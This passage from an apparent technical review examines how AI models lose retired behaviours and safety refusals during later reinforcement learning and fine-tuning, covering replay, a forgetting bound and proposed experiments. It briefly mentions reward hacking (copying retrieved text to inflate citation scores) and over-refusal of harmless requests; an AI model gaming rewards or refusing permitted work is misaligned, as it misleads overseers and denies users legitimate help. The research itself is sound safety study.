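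The penalty for malformed output still applied to the remaining tasks throughout, but it didn't prevent the increase on the retired ones. A developer who enforces a rule on some prompts shouldn't assume it will hold equally well on prompts that have been removed from training.

### A training score that hid the loss

The 4B run's training score barely registered the decline. Retiring solved tasks leaves the harder ones, so the plain average reward falls even if the model forgets nothing. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues gave every retired task full marks:

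adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) · r̄) / D

Here D is the number of tasks in the pool, m is the number retired, and r̄ is the average reward on the rest. Between steps 250 and 450, the adjusted reward fell from 0.636 to 0.614, a relative drop of 3.4%. Over the same steps, accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing problems kept out of training, fell from 64.2% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 13.4%. The matched 9B run did not peak on that benchmark until step 600.

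By step 450, retired tasks contributed 0.480 of the 0.614 score, and nobody had measured that part. The later tests allow a rough correction. If retired tasks scored 0.95 at step 250 and 0.85 at step 450, the overall score would have fallen from about 0.62 to 0.54, or 12%. This probably overstates the loss a little, because the 0.85 comes from step 500. A compliance report that counts retired rules as satisfied has the same flaw, which grows as the developer retires more rules.

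### Rates of acquisition and loss

Liu and colleagues also give a simple model of how a training method can stall below full success. Suppose that at each step the model acquires a fraction g of the behaviours it lacks and loses a fraction d of those it has. If q is the share it has after u steps, then

dq/du = g(1 − q) − d·q

Gains and losses balance when the share of behaviours satisfied, q, equals g/(g + d), where g is the rate at which unsatisfied behaviours are gained and d is the rate at which satisfied ones are lost. This leaves a permanent shortfall of d/(g + d), which is about 9% when g is 5% and d is 0.5%. If these behaviours account for 40% of a larger dataset, average reward stays at least 3.6 points below the best attainable.

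In a separate stress test, the team trained the 4B model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. With their final method, the average reward was 95.8% between epochs 200 and 230, where an epoch is one pass through the tasks. If that level was steady, the model was acquiring behaviours about 23 times as fast as it was losing them.

If nothing else in training exercises the behaviour after its rule is retired, g drops to zero and the shortfall becomes d/d, or 100%, so the model eventually loses the behaviour completely. The 4B model's success rate on R2E-Gym fell from 95.4% to 87.4% in 150 steps, or about 0.06% of its current value per step. At that rate, half the behaviour would be gone after roughly 1,200 steps, but two measurements aren't enough to show that the rate is constant. The remaining tasks probably exercise many of the same skills, so g would stay above zero and the decline would level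 off.

### Three criteria that held up

The result for ARISE, the method that retires criteria once the agent passes them at least 90% of the time, is more reassuring. Feng and colleagues followed three criteria retired during the training of their 27-billion-parameter agent: diagnosing failures and adapting (retired at step 60), covering all of the input (step 50), and complying with explicit constraints (step 80). For each criterion, they reran the tasks sampled in the ten steps before its retirement at steps 100 and 150. They kept the criterion's wording and scoring the same but withheld the written advice that sometimes accompanied criteria in training. All three pass rates fluctuated but stayed above 90% at both checkpoints.

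These three criteria came from the 21 that ARISE retired. If 12 of the 21 had fallen below 90%, even a random sample of three would have missed all 12 about 6% of the time. The 90% threshold is also lenient. A criterion whose pass rate fell from 99% to 91% would count as holding, although the agent would be failing it nine times as often.

Other parts of training may have supported these behaviours after retirement. The agent was still rewarded for completing tasks, and an agent that covers all of the input is more likely to do so. ARISE also kept a criterion that required the agent to check its output against an exact specification, which overlaps with complying with explicit constraints. The result is good evidence that some work habits survive 70 to 100 further steps under these conditions, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of regression. About 21% of the reviews in another method, ReMind,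 showed some regression.

### Forgetting without retirement

Both Arctic-SWE models retired tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the 4B model would have kept its skills if the tasks had stayed. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) found forgetting even when every prompt stayed in the pool and was equally likely to be selected at every step.

Shen and colleagues attribute what they call "endogenous forgetting" to shifts in the data that drive the updates, which occur even though the pool of prompts is fixed. Group-relative training learns only from prompts with mixed results. As the policy changes, different prompts produce mixed results, and the responses to each prompt change too.

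To isolate the effect of this shift, the researchers collected the successful responses that had driven the updates in a reinforcement-learning run. They then trained two fresh copies of the starting model to imitate these responses in a single pass. One copy saw them in the order the run had produced them, and the other saw them in shuffled order. The examples and settings were identical, so any difference between the copies comes from the order.

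For each test prompt, the team estimated the model's probability of success at a series of checkpoints and recorded the best value so far. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting value to the best. The unrecovered loss is the average drop from the best value to the current one. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss, so accuracy can rise even while the model forgets a lot.

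| Task and model | Final accuracy, original order | Final accuracy, shuffled | Unrecovered loss, original order | Unrecovered loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 | 47.9 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2-3B | 21.5 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2-3B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 12.4 | 4.3 |
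| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 62.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The original order led to more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six settings. It also led to larger gains in all six, and in two of them the extra gain outweighed the extra loss. For Llama on coding, the gain was 41.8 points in the original order and 37.5 after shuffling, but the difference in losses was almost twice the difference in gains.

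Random error can look like forgetting in these measures, because the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a prompt's true success rate stays at 50% and the team samples 160 responses at each of ten checkpoints. On average, the best estimate would be about six points too high, so the prompt would appear to have lost that much. Shen and colleagues correct for this by choosing the best checkpoint with half of the responses and measuring its success rate with the other half. The corrected estimate tends to understate forgetting.

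A repeat of the experiment included the responses from groups in which every attempt had succeeded, which the main experiment had left out. Unrecovered loss was again higher in the original order in all six settings. Mastered prompts stayed in the data this time, so their absence can't be the only cause of forgetting. If the same holds for rules, a developer who never drops any from training could still see some of them weaken as the rest of training changes.

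#### Oscillation of single prompts

Averages also hide prompts that the model learns, loses and learns again. For each prompt, Shen and colleagues added up the absolute changes in success rate between consecutive checkpoints. A prompt whose success rate goes from 20% to 90%, back to 30% and then up to 80% has a total of 1.8, though its net change is only 0.6. Steady improvement can't produce a total above 1, so a higher total means that the success rate reversed direction.

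More prompts had large totals in the original order than after shuffling. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, the share of prompts that improved without a detected decline was 8.3% in the original order, 17.5% after shuffling, and 4.3% in ordinary reinforcement learning.

As with oscillating penalty weights, a clean group may catch the model at the top of a swing, just before its success rate falls.

### What replay changed

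Replay trains the model again on stored examples of its earlier successes, so unlike shuffling, it doesn't need examples that a live training run hasn't produced yet. In the supervised experiments, the team kept the original order and paired each batch with an equally large batch of earlier successes. Unrecovered loss fell in all six settings, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, but final accuracy rose in only three. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the logic puzzles, and on coding by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.1 for Llama.

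In reinforcement learning, replay added a term to the objective that raised the probability of stored successes, with a weight of 0.1. The team tested eight combinations of task and model. Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven and raised accuracy in seven, though some of the increases were small. The exceptions were different settings:

- For Llama on coding, loss fell from 9.1 to 6.6 points, but the model also gained less, and accuracy slipped from 60.5% to 59.6%.
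- On a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, loss rose from 0.2 to 1.7 points, but accuracy went from 31.8% to 58.6%. Without replay, the model had stopped learning early and had little to forget.

Replay reduced the attained gain in six of the eight settings, so it seems to sacrifice some new learning to protect old behaviour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developer stands to lose. A small loss of coding accuracy may be acceptable if it preserves a safety rule, but these experiments didn't test any safety rules.

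The team also tried the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. On maths, it allowed more forgetting than replay did and limited new gains. The penalty can protect only what the starting model could already do. If a model learned a rule during reinforcement learning, pulling it back towards the starting model may even weaken that rule.

A developer can't apply this replay scheme unchanged to retired rules. It gives each prompt a priority equal to one minus the success rate in its most recent group, and updates that rate only when ordinary training samples the prompt again. A prompt retired after eight successes would therefore stay at a priority of zero. The developer would need to give retired prompts a minimum priority or test them periodically.

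### A bound on how far success can fall

Larger updates made forgetting worse in one set of maths experiments by Shen and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed at the two highest learning rates, while training with replay remained stable. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general limit on how much a model can lose for a given amount of later change.

Their method places written criteria in the prompt while the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The criteria appear less and less often, and are absent for the last tenth of training. The bound is on the success rate after the criteria are gone. Since it doesn't depend on what the criteria were or how they entered training, it also applies to a rule that a developer removes from the reward.

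An update slightly changes the log-probability of every response the model could give. The size of the update is the root mean square of these changes, with each response weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. Adding up the sizes of all the updates after withdrawal gives the path length P. (The exact version is an integral based on Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters.) If p₀ is the success rate at withdrawal and p₁ the rate at the end, then

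|arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₀| ≤ P/2

The proof uses the fact that an update changes the success rate p only to the extent that it favours successful responses over failed ones. A pass-or-fail outcome has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so a small update of size s can change p by at most s·√(p(1 − p)). This limit is smallest near 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. If we measure the success rate as arcsin(√p) instead of p, the limit is s/2 everywhere, and adding up the updates gives the bound.

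Suppose the success rate starts at 0.97 and the later path length is 0.4. Arcsin √0.97 is about 1.397, and subtracting half the path length, 0.2, leaves 1.197. The squared sine of 1.197 is 0.866, so the success rate can't fall below about 0.87. The table gives the guaranteed minimum for other path lengths and for a rule that starts with one violation in 10,000 responses.

| Later path length | Minimum from 97% | Minimum from 99.99% |
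|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 95.7% |
| 1 | 61% | 76% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% |

The bound is a weak safeguard for rules against rare and serious harms. Even at a path length of 0.1, it would allow the violation rate to rise from 0.01% to about 0.36%, or 36 times as high.

It can also be used to work out a minimum path length from a change in success rate. The 4B model's success rate on the retired R2E-Gym tasks fell from 95.4% to 87.4%, so its path length on those tasks must have been at least 0.29. The true figure was probably much larger, because path length also counts changes that later updates undo and changes unrelated to success.

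#### Assumptions and measurement

The bound assumes finite sets of prompts and responses, which length limits guarantee. It also assumes that the policy gives every response a nonzero probability, which isn't true of sampling methods that discard unlikely words, and that these probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. The prompts and the definition of success must also stay the same, so the bound doesn't cover new kinds of requests. Because the bound applies to an average over prompts, success on an uncommon type of prompt can collapse while the average stays above the minimum.

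After each update, a developer could in principle estimate the path length by sampling responses to the rule's prompts and comparing their log-probabilities under the model before and after the update. But the developer wants to know the success rate, and a judge could measure that directly by scoring the same responses.

The bound also becomes uninformative after only a few updates when responses are long. Suppose an update typically changes the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) by 0.001. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the total change is typically about 0.1, because the squares of the changes add up. After 28 such updates the path length reaches 2.8, and the bound no longer rules out a fall from 97% to zero. The bound supports keeping later training short and its updates small, but it can't replace a fresh test.

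### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues suggest that the 4B model lacked the capacity to retain what it had mastered while learning the harder tasks that remained. Their comparison supports this because both models trained on the same pool under the same settings, but it rests on one run per model. The stable ARISE criteria also came from a larger model. However, Shen and colleagues measured the largest loss in their largest model. Without replay, Qwen3-8B lost 17.5 points on maths, compared with 9.6 and 7.7 for the two 3B models. Qwen3-8B had also gained more, but it lost a slightly larger share of its gain. A larger model may forget less, but a developer can't assume that 8 or 9 billion parameters are enough to prevent forgetting.

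The length of later training could also explain some of the disagreement. In an earlier Arctic-SWE run with the 4B model, the team re-tested 988 retired tasks at step 250 and found that accuracy was no lower on tasks retired longer ago. In the main run, the decline on SWE-bench Verified began only after step 250. The last ARISE check was at step 150, which may have been too early to catch a similar decline. But step counts are hard to compare across projects, because the size of an update depends on the learning rate, the batch and the model.

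Overlap between a retired behaviour and the remaining training probably matters too, because tasks that still exercise the behaviour keep g in the earlier formula above zero. ARISE continued to reward task completion and at least one closely related habit. The Arctic-SWE models also kept practising bug repair with the same tools, but on tasks they found harder. Overlap can't easily explain why one model forgot and the other didn't, because their remaining tasks were largely the same.

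Training three copies of the 4B model from step 350 could separate these causes. One copy would continue as before, another would have the retired tasks returned to its pool, and the third would replay stored successes. Testing all three on the retired tasks every 50 steps would show when the decline starts and whether either change prevents it. Repeating the trial with larger models would test the effect of capacity.

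All of these experiments measured skills and work habits that usually help a model earn reward. When such a behaviour weakens, the model tends to score lower on similar tasks, and training on those tasks can bring it back. Training may not reinforce a safety rule in this way. If breaking the rule earns more reward, compliance could disappear much faster than the 4B model's coding skills did. But a simple refusal may be easier to retain than the ability to repair a complex program, so these results can't predict how quickly a model would lose a retired safety rule.

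## How later fine-tuning affects safety behaviour

Safety behaviour can also weaken when later training leaves it out, even if the new training data are harmless. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, has often weakened it substantially, while reinforcement learning has usually weakened it less. But nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that removed every safety example at once, a much bigger change than dropping one satisfied rule.

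Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a chat model respond more harmfully. They fine-tuned two models of that time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Safety weakened more consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in the other categories.

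Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour even if the model almost never gave harmful answers beforehand. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral 7B on pairs of safe and unsafe responses until only 0.06% of its answers to harmful test prompts were harmful. After they fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless examples, the figure rose to 75.4%. A developer could not have predicted this from the first model's test results.

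Other models have lost much less. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on ordinary harmless data largely preserved their refusals. The models and training settings differ too much between these studies to tell why the results differ.

### Mixing safety data back in

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety behaviour as a problem of continual learning, where a model must learn tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones. They first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school maths, film-review classification or Python code. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response, after each kind of fine-tuning.

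| Method | How it protects safety | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| DER | Replays safety examples and matches the safe model's original outputs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| LwF | Keeps internal representations close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
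| EWC | Penalises changes to parameters important for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

The new task made a large difference. Learning to classify film reviews did little damage, while learning maths undid most of the safety training. DER, short for dark experience replay, gave the best overall balance of safety and accuracy. It adds a term to the training loss:

loss = loss on the new task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

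Here x is a stored harmful prompt with its refusal, z is the set of raw scores that the safe model gave to next tokens before fine-tuning, and f(x) is the current model's set of scores. The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the current scores close to the stored ones. For maths, the store held only 250 examples, 5% of the size of the task data.

The 66% figure may overstate the danger to a commercial model. Alssum and colleagues installed the safety behaviour themselves with 10,000 examples, and more extensive safety training might be harder to undo.

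DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In runs where a tenth of the task data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues found that after maths training the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The 1.3% rate isn't a good target, because the ordinary model complied with almost everything.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, investigated which safety examples work best. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. In a preliminary test, they compared four types of safety example, defined by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. They then compared random selection with a method that picks such refusals evenly across categories of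 harm. Without safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals balanced across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples, where it cut the rate by about seven points. By 500 examples the advantage was less than one point. Quantity mattered more, since 250 random examples did better than 150 selected ones. But models trained on more examples also refused more harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Safety improved little beyond 500 examples, so adding more may not be worth the extra refusals.

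The main runs apparently started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training. They therefore show how well a few examples teach refusal, which is slightly different from preserving it. A smaller test included Llama 3 Instruct, which already had safety training. With 100 examples, its harm score on a scale of 0 to 4 was 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random selection.

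Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data doesn't always restore a model's original level of safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses that received the top harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

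All the losses above came from supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. After a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned general-knowledge questions, its average score on other tasks fell by 28.9 points under supervised fine-tuning but only 0.3 under GRPO. Two of those other tasks were safety tests, but the averages also include other abilities, so we can't tell from them how much safety itself changed.

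The team attributes the difference to the training data. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of responses the model has just produced, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards responses it would rarely give. Removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model made little difference in most settings, so the penalty probably isn't the main protection.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured safety directly with five sets of harmful prompts. On average, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers lowered it by 3.2 points.

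These averages aren't directly comparable, because several of the reinforcement-learning runs started from models that were not very safe to begin with. One of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets. A fairer comparison uses the three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though their training data differed.

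| Model | Harmful responses on BeaverTails |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before further training | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 15.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning also did damage, but much less. The model's rate rose by 5.8 points on the set of 1,000 prompts, which is nearly four standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance. On the four smaller sets, its rate changed by no more than 2.5 points in either direction.

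Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little loss. Let s be the probability that a type of response is safe, g the probability that it earns the reward, and β the strength of the divergence penalty. For each prompt, the change in expected safety at the optimum is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This matches the earlier result that a rule stays inactive if breaking it gains nothing (Δ = 0).

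In a neural network, though, training changes response probabilities only through shared parameters, so an update that improves maths answers can also weaken refusals. The theorem shows when the training objective doesn't reward reducing safety, but it doesn't rule out a reduction as a side effect.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a large side effect of this kind. They made two copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model. One finished its pretraining on 500 million tokens of web text, and the other on the same amount of text about safety. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals. Afterwards, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following.

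The team then used GRPO to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward unrelated to safety. The copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. But refusal of harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 6.1 points in the other. Two checkpoints can therefore pass the same checks and still differ in how well they keep a behaviour, which a test of whether a rule is inactive doesn't measure.

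The copy trained on the safety text kept more refusals, but it also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier. In a related experiment with preference training, the safety text gave an advantage of 9.1 points when it came after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, but only about 0.5 points when the same amount came after 4 trillion.

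### Safety across several training stages

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so safety can rise in one and fall in the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its Instruct version answers directly, while its Think version reasons at length first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. The table shows, for two sets of harmful prompts, the share of final answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

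| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the finished Instruct model still gave twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it did after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested safety only after the first stage would have missed this increase. The stages differed in both data and method, so the figures don't establish which was responsible.

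Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by giving two copies of a model the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, followed by the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text had come last and by 36 points when it had come first.

### Why safety behaviour weakens

Fine-tuning may weaken safety behaviour because new skills depend on the same parameters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples altered the internal directions associated with refusal. But harmful examples directly train a model not to refuse, so this result doesn't explain why harmless training also weakens safety behaviour.

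A-GEM changes a training update only when it conflicts with stored safety examples, and then removes only the conflicting part. This cut the attack success rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.9%, so conflicting updates probably caused most of the loss of safety behaviour. EWC, which is meant to protect the individual parameters that matter for safety, left the rate at 44.8%. It may have estimated the parameters' importance poorly, or the safety behaviour may have been spread across too many parameters.

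Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". If a refusal depends on a stock opening, later training that changes how the model begins its answers could remove the refusal. The team also found that a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, and could produce either almost perfectly after roughly 100 steps. This suggests it was learning to repeat a phrase with little regard to the request.

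Zhang and colleagues then replaced fixed refusals with responses that explained why each request was harmful. They tested three models after safety training and again after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before and after | Explanations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
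| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations gave fewer harmful responses after later fine-tuning than those trained on fixed refusals in all three cases, but they had also given fewer before it. Qwen's rate of harmful responses rose by 30 points with explanations and 26 with fixed refusals, so training on explanations made it safer without making that safety last longer. Llama was the only model whose rate rose clearly less with explanations.

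The team also extended safety training beyond the opening words. The final harmful rate was higher in eight of nine comparisons, although this change should have lowered it if shallow training were the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unsafe text placed before the safe response in these training examples may have encouraged harmful answers.

Training on a narrow set of examples can also change behaviour much more broadly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, the share of its responses given the highest harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% across the whole test. Wang and colleagues find that harmless data can have a broad effect too, if the change it teaches isn't tied to a narrow feature of the training prompts. Training that rewards violations of a retired rule might therefore also weaken compliance with rules still in force, though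 neither group tested this.

### The missing single-rule experiment

None of these studies drops one satisfied rule from training while keeping the rest. Most use no safety data at all in the later training, so the results could overstate or understate the risk of dropping a single rule.

Studies of later fine-tuning would overstate the risk of dropping a satisfied rule if the remaining rules help to protect it. Some protection seems likely, since training on a few hundred refusals reduced harmful responses to a wide range of prompts, but it may be incomplete. When Pham and colleagues used 150 examples, the attack success rate was 23.4% with examples balanced across categories of harm and 27.4% with examples chosen at random. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that examples from one category don't fully cover another. The uneven losses that Qi and colleagues found also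 suggest this.

The results would understate the risk if breaking the retired rule earns more reward, since fine-tuning on harmless examples doesn't usually reward violations directly.

A larger version of the trial branch described earlier could resolve this question. Suppose a checkpoint satisfies 20 rules and the developer wants to test the effect of retiring one of them, the target rule. The developer would start four branches from that checkpoint.

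| Branch | Rules in force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | All 20 | Measures any decline that happens even with every rule in force |
| Target retired | 19, without the target rule | Measures the effect of retiring the target rule |
| Other rule retired | 19, without an unrelated rule | Shows whether the effect is specific to the target rule |
| No rules | None | Connects the result to existing studies |

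As in the smaller trial, the branches would differ only in their rules, so the prompts that test the retired rule should stay in training, with only that rule's score removed. If the rule was taught through example conversations, neutral conversations of similar length could replace them.

The developer should repeat the experiment with at least two target rules, including one whose violation raises the rest of the reward and one whose violation doesn't. The developer should also vary the type of later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a suitable set to test safety training: supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, supervised fine-tuning on maths, and reinforcement learning on AI-generated preferences.

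Every 50 steps, the developer would test all the branches with new prompts that make breaking the target rule tempting. In the same session, the developer should test the other 19 rules to see whether damage spreads, and include harmless requests to detect needless refusals. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 responses per branch, each to a different prompt. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many.

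Each branch also needs several random seeds, matched across branches. In the GRPO experiment by Lu and colleagues, each branch's loss of refusals varied by about three points between seeds, but the difference between the branches varied by only one point.

A rise in violations only in the branch that dropped the target rule would show that the rule still needs enforcing. If the model in that branch also breaks other rules more often, restoring the target rule alone may not fix this.

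## Keeping retired rules in force at low cost

Running four branches with several seeds for each of 20 rules would take far more computation than enforcing the rules. A developer who lacks the computation for such tests can still choose something between scoring a satisfied rule on every response and deleting it. The options that take less computation keep the rule partly in force, but some only detect violations and others correct them weakly.

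### Between full enforcement and deletion

Full enforcement penalises a violation in the step where it appears. It requires the most judging and can make a model overcautious. Deleting a rule requires no judging, but nobody then sees the violations.

A developer can combine the two by making some rules permanent and adding and dropping the others during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Tian and colleagues rebuilt for video scripts. It keeps the criteria that a language model wrote before training began, but can drop the others. Those include prohibitions against reward hacking, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. Once no response copies, the method drops the prohibition and restores it only if the language model detects copying again. *RubricEM* (2026) also keeps some criteria throughout training, but applies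 them only to the agent's final answer, not to its planning or research. A developer concerned with safety would choose which rules to make permanent by how much harm a violation could do.

Fixed rules need not reduce quality. In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with a rubric that changed throughout training scored 41.2% on a set of hard science questions. A model trained with the final version of that rubric from the start scored 40.9%, and one trained with the initial rubric scored 38.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having better criteria rather than from changing them during training.

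The developer can also score a rule on a random share of the prompts. Suppose breaking the rule raises the task score by Δ, the rule has weight w, and the developer scores it on a share s of prompts. The average penalty for breaking the rule is then s × w, which has to exceed Δ to outweigh the gain. If w is 1 and Δ is 0.2, the developer has to score the rule on more than a fifth of the prompts.

Raising the penalty weight w to make up for counting the rule in only some groups may fail if the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If one rollout in eight gains Δ in reward by breaking the rule and the rollouts are otherwise equal, that rollout's advantage is about −2.65 when the rule counts and +2.65 when it doesn't, for any w above Δ. The rule therefore has to count in more than half of the groups to discourage violations on average.

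A minimum penalty weight keeps the rule in the reward at reduced strength. In SERPO, Wang and colleagues give every criterion in the pool at least a small weight, even if it no longer separates good responses from bad ones. But every response must still be judged against the rule, and the weight has no effect until a sampled response breaks the rule. Full compliance can be common. *RuACT* (2026) reports a medical training run in which every sampled response satisfied the criterion in 36% of 122,768 observations.

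*RuACT* recovers some signal from a satisfied criterion by splitting it into as many as three finer ones. For example, a rule to ask before deleting files could be split into naming the files and waiting for an explicit yes. The original criterion keeps half of its weight, and the finer ones share the other half. This weakens a safety rule, because a response that breaks the original rule but meets the finer criteria incurs only half the original penalty, which may be less than it gains by breaking the rule.

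Replay reduced forgetting in most of the experiments by Shen and colleagues. It needs no new judging, but it doesn't show whether the policy still follows the rule.

A developer can also limit how far later training moves the policy. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, do this only on prompts where all 16 rollouts are correct. Let d be the change that an update makes to a token's log-probability. The method ignores any change of up to 0.01 in either direction. Beyond that, it adds a penalty of

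(e^d − d − 1) − (e^c − c − 1)

where c is 0.01 or −0.01, with the same sign as d. Without the limit, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on newly mastered prompts was only about 95% one step later. Part of that drop is luck, since not every run of 16 successes would repeat even with an unchanged policy. With the limit, accuracy still fell slightly but fluctuated less. Removing the limit from the full method lowered scores on three maths benchmarks by between 1.7 and 4.2 points.

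The limit applies to each update separately, so it doesn't prevent slow drift. A token's log-probability can fall by 0.01 in every update without penalty, and after 100 such updates the token is about 2.7 times less likely. The limit also protects a rule only on prompts that test it.

### Periodic review in ReMind

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe ReMind, a review system they built for tasks with checkable answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with images, using 256 prompts per training step and eight rollouts per prompt. ReMind works in four steps.

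1. When all eight rollouts on an ordinary training prompt are correct, ReMind adds the prompt to a queue with a probability of 25%. The queue stores the prompt but not the responses.
2. Every five steps, prompts from the front of the queue replace 10% of the batch. Review therefore uses about 2% of all training prompts, and the number of rollouts stays the same.
3. The current policy produces fresh rollouts for these prompts, which go through the usual scoring and update.
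4. If all eight are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. If some are wrong, the mixed results help to correct the policy in that update, and the prompt goes to the back of the queue for another review.

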